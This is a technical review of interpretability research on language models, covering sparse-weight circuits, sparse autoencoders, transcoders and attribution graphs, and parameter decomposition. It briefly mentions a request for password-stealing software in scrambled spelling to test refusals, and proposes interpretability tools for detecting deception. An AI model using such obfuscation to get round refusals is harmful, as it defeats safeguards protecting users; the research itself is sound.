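1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to its own channel of the residual stream.
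2. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for the token where the first of these channels is active, which is the opening quotation mark. It ignores everything in between.
3. The head copies the value of the other channel, which gives the type of mark, to the current position.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

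This is very close to the program a person would write. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance, because there are so few edges.

Another circuit predicts whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10, so the circuit can wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were a short flat list.

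The researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence than a low loss after pruning, because nobody had looked for this mistake before the prediction.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate, though. The researchers removed some parts by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They only partially explain a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

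### Costs and bridges

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for solid blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

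They also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which is itself small by current standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes going beyond that size as a challenge.

One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models, in both directions, before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the bridges to translate accurately, and the whole system to match the dense model's predictions when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

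The team then changed one readable channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. When they switched the quotation-mark channel from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

This shows that the translated direction influences the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model calculates the answer through the same steps as the sparse one. The sparse model in these tests also had only four layers. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, which would avoid the work of explaining a whole frontier model.

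### When pruning invents a circuit

We can trust the circuits only as much as we trust the pruning that finds them. In 2026, a researcher repeated the work using models trained on simple stories and found a serious problem with it.

The main result held up fairly well. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun-choice tasks. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked readable.

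The researcher then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

This is less surprising given that there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000, and the nonsense task requires the right word for only ten names. A search through that many combinations can find one whose leftover signals happen to add up to the right answers. The real circuit was a third of the size, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but finding a small circuit that works doesn't prove that the model uses it.

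Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name.

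The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, so their predictions in such cases were the opposite of what the model does.

Some nodes also changed their roles. One node responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens after pruning.

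This is partly because transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it. If pruning removes most of the activity, the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a weak signal can determine the output. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. In a larger network, it also made the circuits generalise more like the full model, but in a smaller network they generalised less like it.

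The researcher set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With average values, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to the original circuits, but the weakness of the search probably does.

The criticism concerns the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. The bracket circuit correctly predicted a failure in the full model, which a spurious circuit would be unlikely to do. The sixteenfold reduction is less secure, because it compares pruned circuits from two kinds of model, and a stricter search might enlarge the circuits in one more than in the other. Gao and colleagues warned that their circuits fail a tougher test, in which the nodes outside a circuit may take any value they have on ordinary text. Adversarially chosen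 ablations would also make the search stricter.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters, across all the text a model is trained on. Their method, which does not involve searching for circuits, has four steps.

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
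2. Show these tokens and their surroundings to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate conditions as short pieces of Python.
3. Restore the weight only where a condition holds. This should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo at most 25%. The condition may not hold at more than half of all positions.
4. Test the best condition on new text.

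One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters only when the current token is "import" or "from". If the weight is removed, restoring it at those tokens undoes all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere does not help.

The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The stricter test used ten more text samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. The two models trained on stories come from the 2026 replication.

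| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17% | 10% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 5% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports only the single-sample figures. The figures from the stricter test seem more informative, since most of the apparent successes in dense models disappeared on further text. The sparse models kept a much larger share, and about a quarter of the weights with the greatest effect on the loss passed the stricter test. These results don't depend on pruning, so they support sparse training independently of the disputed circuits.

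They still leave at least 85% of the nonzero weights without a reliable description. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the method cannot capture, because the conditions depend only on nearby tokens and not, for example, on whether a phrase refers to a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly argue that most parameters in a sparse model are interpretable if the zeros are included, but the nonzero weights are the ones that need explaining. The conditions also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and the researchers tested them only on the kind of text the models were trained on.

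The descriptions are also longer than the weights they describe. The condition about "import" and "from" takes about 40 characters of Python, or over 300 bits, while the weight takes 16 bits for its value and roughly ten more for its position. A complete list of such conditions would be many times longer than the model. The list could be shorter if related weights shared a description. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights with separate conditions, several of which depend on how many digits the number has. The description "detects numbers" covers most of what these weights do but leaves out the differences between them.

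## Do learned features give a compact graph of a language model?

Sparse training takes so much compute that most language models will probably stay dense. To explain a dense model, researchers usually leave its weights unchanged and look for better units to describe its activity. They train a second network to find these units, called features, and trace how the features affect one another.

### Rewriting activations as features

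The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, turns it into a longer list z with few nonzero entries, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W₂ is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt vector. In the common version that Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, training minimises

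loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes most of its entries to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and larger errors. Some autoencoders omit the penalty and instead keep only the k largest entries.

One public autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features and uses about 65 of them per token to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers. To label a feature, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions serves as an interpretability score.

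### What a dictionary costs in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary of feature directions once, then lists the active features for every token. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the list takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D) bits

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, with 7 bits for each strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance. The dictionary must also be sent. It contains about 19 million numbers, or 307 million bits at 16 bits each, so the autoencoder saves bits overall only after roughly 77,000 tokens.

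A larger dictionary can describe a token with fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits by the same formula. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) Such a dictionary would also explain nothing, much like the invented components that each reproduce a single training example.

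They tested the idea on handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. The narrowest autoencoders described a digit with many small dots and fragments, and the widest used features that looked like whole digits from the data. An autoencoder of intermediate size gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

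The sparsity penalty has no such stopping point. As dictionaries grow, features tend to divide into narrower versions, which researchers call feature splitting. One large dictionary had dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain the problem with two yes-or-no properties, A and B. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table gives an example in which each property is present on 10% of tokens.

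| Tokens with both properties | Average active features, two-feature dictionary | Average active features, three-feature dictionary | Bits per token, two features | Bits per token, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (A and B usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary is always sparser, so a penalty on activity always favours it. But when A and B are independent, the extra feature makes the code slightly longer and adds no information. Minimising description length favours the third feature only when the combination is common enough for a separate feature to shorten the code. This is a principled way to choose a dictionary, but it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the entries.

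### Features from random networks

Readable features are weak evidence that a network has learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. This is probably because text is already structured. Even a random network responds in a similar way each time the word "telephone" appears in its input, so an autoencoder can find a "telephone" feature in its activations.

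Farnik and colleagues looked at the connections between features instead. They trained two autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, and added a penalty on the Jacobian, here the table of slopes between input and output features:

penalty = (λ/k²) × sum of |Jᵢⱼ|

An entry near zero means effectively no edge between the two features. With 32,000 features at each end, the full table has about a billion entries for every token. But the autoencoders keep only k features active at each end, so with k = 32 only 1,024 entries matter, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

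The penalty removed many connections with only a slight loss of accuracy, and the features stayed about as interpretable as before. More importantly, it could make the connections much sparser in a trained model than in the same model with randomised weights. This suggests that training makes the layer's computation easier to separate, and that the sparsity does not come only from the text. The slopes are also a fair measure of the connections, because the layer is nearly linear when written in terms of these features.

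This is some of the most direct evidence for Rimsky's claim that trained networks are easier cases than arbitrary ones, but Farnik and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, and they studied one MLP layer at a time.

### Replacing a layer's calculation

A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it reads. The transcoder is itself an MLP, much wider than the original, and its neurons are the features, only a few of which are active at once. It can replace the layer, so researchers don't have to trace effects through the original neurons.

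Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' strengths a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

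The matrices E read from the stream and the matrices D write to the outputs. JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in all layers plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty levels off for strongly active features, so it mostly discourages having many features active at once.

The team trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

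| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

They then replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. The replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% is low for a replacement. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones, where the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

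A replacement model compresses a language model's activity on an input. Listing 235 of 30 million features takes about 7,500 bits per token by Ayonrinde's formula. But the transcoder's weights take up far more space than the weights they replace. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing power needed to train a transcoder with 2 million features for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Their figure implies a transcoder with about 60 billion parameters, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

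### From Dallas to Austin

To study a single prompt, the team makes a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. They then hold all of these fixed and add the errors back in, so the local model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The result is an attribution graph with four types of node: input tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. The strength of an edge is

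activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold, so the graph accounts for all of the feature's input, although some of that input may come from errors.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Here is a simplified version of the graph for this prompt.

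1. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
2. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour saying "Austin".
4. These features raise the score of "Austin" as the next token.

The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips the intermediate step, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

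The team tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

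These tests are good evidence for the Texas step, particularly since the neuron-level study of Llama found a similar step without any transcoder. But the tests are coarse. Setting features to zero usually had too little effect to change the answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. The experiment's design also guarantees some of the agreement between features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

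"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small part of what the model does.

### How much the graph leaves out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and remove the least influential nodes and edges. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

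The table shows the results for one prompt, which asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
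| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter score counts only the influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In another example graph, before pruning, 61% of the influence could be traced to the prompt, and the other 39% started from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced to the prompt.

The published diagrams are smaller still, because the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Feature splitting makes this necessary. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features, so the transcoders that captured more of the model's activity also left more features to group.

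A shorter graph can also be less faithful. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

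The team measured faithfulness more broadly by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from Goodfire, another interpretability company, broadly confirms that cross-layer transcoders find real structure, but also suggests that different sparse models may divide up the same mechanism differently.

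The graphs work especially poorly on unusual prompts. In one test, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace what had caused the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. Explaining why it invented an answer may require knowing why those features were inactive.

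### Explaining attention

The original graphs take attention patterns as given, which sometimes leaves out the interesting part of the calculation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score from two vectors, one at the current token (the query side) and one at the earlier token (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

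score = sum of (query feature i)ᵀ W (key feature j)

plus terms for biases and errors, where W is a matrix belonging to the head. For the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt, because it follows the title "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could see at "Sally", the model suggested other common aunts' names instead.

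They also explained how the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The attention heads involved respond to features that mark a correct answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed which answer the model chose.

The extension makes the graphs longer. With 200 active features at each of two tokens, there are 40,000 feature pairs for a single head, and a mechanism can be spread over many heads. The Aunt Sally experiment changed 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The method also explains the score at each position but doesn't automatically show why one position scored higher than the others. To follow attention through every layer, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to autoencoders, which made the edges through MLP layers less reliable.

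Other researchers are looking for better ways to break attention into parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's heads with many more, simpler ones, only a few of which are active per token. In 2026, the research group OpenMOSS combined these with transcoders, so that features replace attention as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs built this way for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares tokens into a few readable components.

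Evidence from much larger models is less convincing. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. On addition modulo 113, circuits of 49 to 347 nodes kept about 91% of the behaviour. But the paper's "transcoders" reconstruct their own input activations, which makes them closer to autoencoders. The circuits also leave out attention heads. In a transformer, only attention can bring information about the two numbers to the same position, so a circuit without it can't fully explain how the model adds them.

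### From one prompt to the whole model

A graph for the Dallas prompt covers only one sentence. A graph of the whole model would need feature-to-feature weights that hold for every prompt. For features in different layers, the obvious choice is the virtual weight, which measures how closely the direction one feature writes aligns with the direction another reads.

But superposition forces unrelated features to overlap. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A later feature that reads the first one at full strength also receives −0.5 times each of the others. These extra connections, called interference weights, are a side effect of the overlap. They may never matter if the three features never occur together, but they still appear in the list of weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that avoiding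 them was the main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

They also found that interference weights can be recognised in toy models by training two copies from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

One method that takes less compute in large models is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made a feature's strongest connections easier to understand. However, it can miss a feature that suppresses another, because the two are never active at once.

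They had more success when they looked only at the features active on two-digit addition problems, where most of the connections made sense. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed into features for answers ending in 5, and a parallel path estimates the size of the answer. This matches the many small rules that other researchers found in language models' neurons, and also shows how such rules connect.

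In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to describe a whole one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters this way. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all.

In one example of interference, the largest direct virtual weight for the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model nearly always override this weight, and whenever it does affect the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

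The team estimated how much each weight affects the model's predictions and deleted the least effective ones.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | Large |

Most of the virtual weights can be removed, but a description that predicts nearly as well as the original model still has many times more weights than the model has parameters. Better filtering would probably not solve this, because nearly half the weights in a random sample improved the predictions on average. About 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, and the estimate doesn't account for how deleting one weight changes the effect of others.

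Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser in different units. For example, many separate connections between tokens might reduce to one rule about parts of speech. That is possible, but it would require finding new features, not just deleting connections between the current ones. Splitting the model's own weights into components instead of training a transcoder would not by itself avoid the problem, because those components also interact through the crowded residual stream.

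Discarding interference could also be risky. A connection that never matters in the training data might matter on an unusual input, and some researchers think interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah, Turner and Conerly think safety research can quite likely ignore most of these connections, but they are not fully convinced. They argue that the connections aren't useful to the model. That is a reason to expect no deliberate behaviour in them, but it doesn't rule out accidental failures.

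## Can a network's weights be split into a few simple parts?

A transcoder only imitates the layers it replaces, so a graph of its features may describe the transcoder better than the original layers. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into parts. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* argues that researchers still interpret the information flowing through a network better than they understand the machinery that processes it. If each output depended on only a few simple parts of the weights, those parts could be the nodes of a short graph.

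### Reading one direction and writing another

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of C subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. It measures how strongly x points along its direction v, then adds that much of its direction u to the output. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but writing down one of its subcomponents takes only 1,536 numbers, 768 each for u and v.

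A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. For example, the two-dimensional matrix that leaves every vector unchanged can be split into one subcomponent for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, or into one for each diagonal. If every input lies along one of the diagonals, the first split needs both subcomponents on every input, while the second needs only one. Parameter decomposition searches for the split that needs the fewest subcomponents per input, so it would choose the diagonals. A split can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations that are in superposition.

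### From attributions to random ablation

Braun and colleagues published the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the network with only the sum of the k most important. Training adjusted the components so that this partial network reproduced the original network's output, all the components summed to the original weights, and each component was simple.

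*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in this approach. Every component takes up as much memory as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would hold 280 billion numbers. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and a poor choice spoils the result. Gradients are often a bad guide to what a component does.

Their own method, from June 2025, replaces the full-size components with subcomponents. It also replaces gradients with ablation: a subcomponent is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can remove it without changing the output. A small helper network for each subcomponent predicts its importance g, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

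m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on, and one with g = 0.6 anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Two of the four losses penalise changes in the output under these masks, either in all the matrices together or in one at a time. The third keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and the fourth pushes every g towards zero. Nobody has to choose k, because the number of important subcomponents can differ from input to input.

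The method found the known mechanisms in every toy model its inventors tried, including two that had been too difficult for the earlier method. But they did not test it on a language model.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method by letting the importance predictor compare positions in a text, because the same word can matter at one position and not at another. They first decomposed a two-layer transformer that had learned to copy in the way induction heads do. Five of its six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The sixth used 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

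Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing two of them in the first MLP layer made "basketball" much less likely, with little effect on unrelated sentences. With so little data, though, training can use the inactive subcomponents to build a smaller circuit that the original network does not contain. They added losses to discourage this, but a decomposition that needs 96 subcomponents for two sentences is still far from a full description of GPT-2.

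### Why removal has to work in any combination

The masks are meant to rule out decompositions like the lookup table described earlier, which has one invented component for each training example. A network with a single weight is enough to show how this works.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by 3, and there are 100 training examples. We invent 100 components, each equal to 3, and declare each one important only on its own example. We then add a component equal to −297, so that all 101 sum to 3.

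This decomposition passes two obvious checks but fails a stricter one. With every component on, the network multiplies by 3. With only the important component on, it also multiplies by 3, so every example appears to need just one component out of 101. But with one unimportant component also on, the network multiplies by 6, or by 4.5 if that component is half on. To detect this failure, a test has to remove the unimportant components in arbitrary combinations and by arbitrary amounts.

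The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work for both, because the extra components do no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations this way until they cover the whole network. With the invented components, merging the explanations of just two examples gives the wrong answer on both.

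### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks are rarely the most damaging ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, an adversary (an optimiser that searches for the worst permitted masks) could make the predictions worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains the decomposition to withstand an adversary that adjusts its masks at every training step to do more damage.

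The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks the adversary finds | Unimportant subcomponents are removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same on average, which also stops training from stalling early |
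| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | Few subcomponents matter on any input |
| Frequency minimality | gᵖ × log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch) | Each subcomponent does one job |
| Leftover penalty | The squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the third term gets closer to a count of the important subcomponents. A leftover matrix holds whatever the subcomponents don't capture. The method always treats this matrix as unimportant, so the adversary can remove it.

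The frequency term is new in this method. A rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple, because it can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Suppose such a subcomponent matters at 1,000 positions in a batch, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the importance term at 1,000 but lowers the frequency term from 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,970 to 2 × 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,970, so the frequency term favors the split.

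An adversary can also be too strong. If a network computes in superposition, its idle circuits add a little noise. The noise mostly cancels, but its worst-case total is far larger, as with the small errors in worst-case proofs. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions could change the output even if the decomposition is sensible. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues test their decomposition with an adversary that must use the same settings on a whole batch of texts, so it can exploit systematic faults more easily than accidents in one text. They don't know how much robustness a decomposition ought to have.

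### A language model in 38,912 pieces

They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text dataset. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, 9,972 were in use at the end of training. An average token position needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%.

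The table shows how well the model predicts text when only subcomponents run, without the leftover matrices. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
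| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to training with 18% less compute. By this measure, the 205 important subcomponents perform like a model trained with much less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder recovered 10% of the training compute, though percentages for such different models may not be comparable.

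The adversary does far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step and 320-step searches made the model give high probability to wrong tokens. Noise in superposition may make some of this unavoidable. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is possible, and they are unsure whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined.

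Many of the subcomponents have recognisable functions, including in attention, which has been hard to break up with other methods. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent make the model attend to recent tokens. Both are important at more than 96% of positions and are spread over several heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another pair responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" when the word "it" came earlier, as in "it is unusual". The pair is a crude detector, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, but a graph could show it as a single connection.

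### Where the saving is

A subcomponent of an attention matrix holds 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix holds 3,840. We can use these sizes to estimate how much the method has compressed the weights.

| Object | Count | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The original matrices | 24 | 28 million |
| All subcomponents | 38,912 | 121 million |
| Subcomponents in use | 9,972 | 15 to 38 million |
| Subcomponents needed at one position | 205 | 0.3 to 0.8 million |

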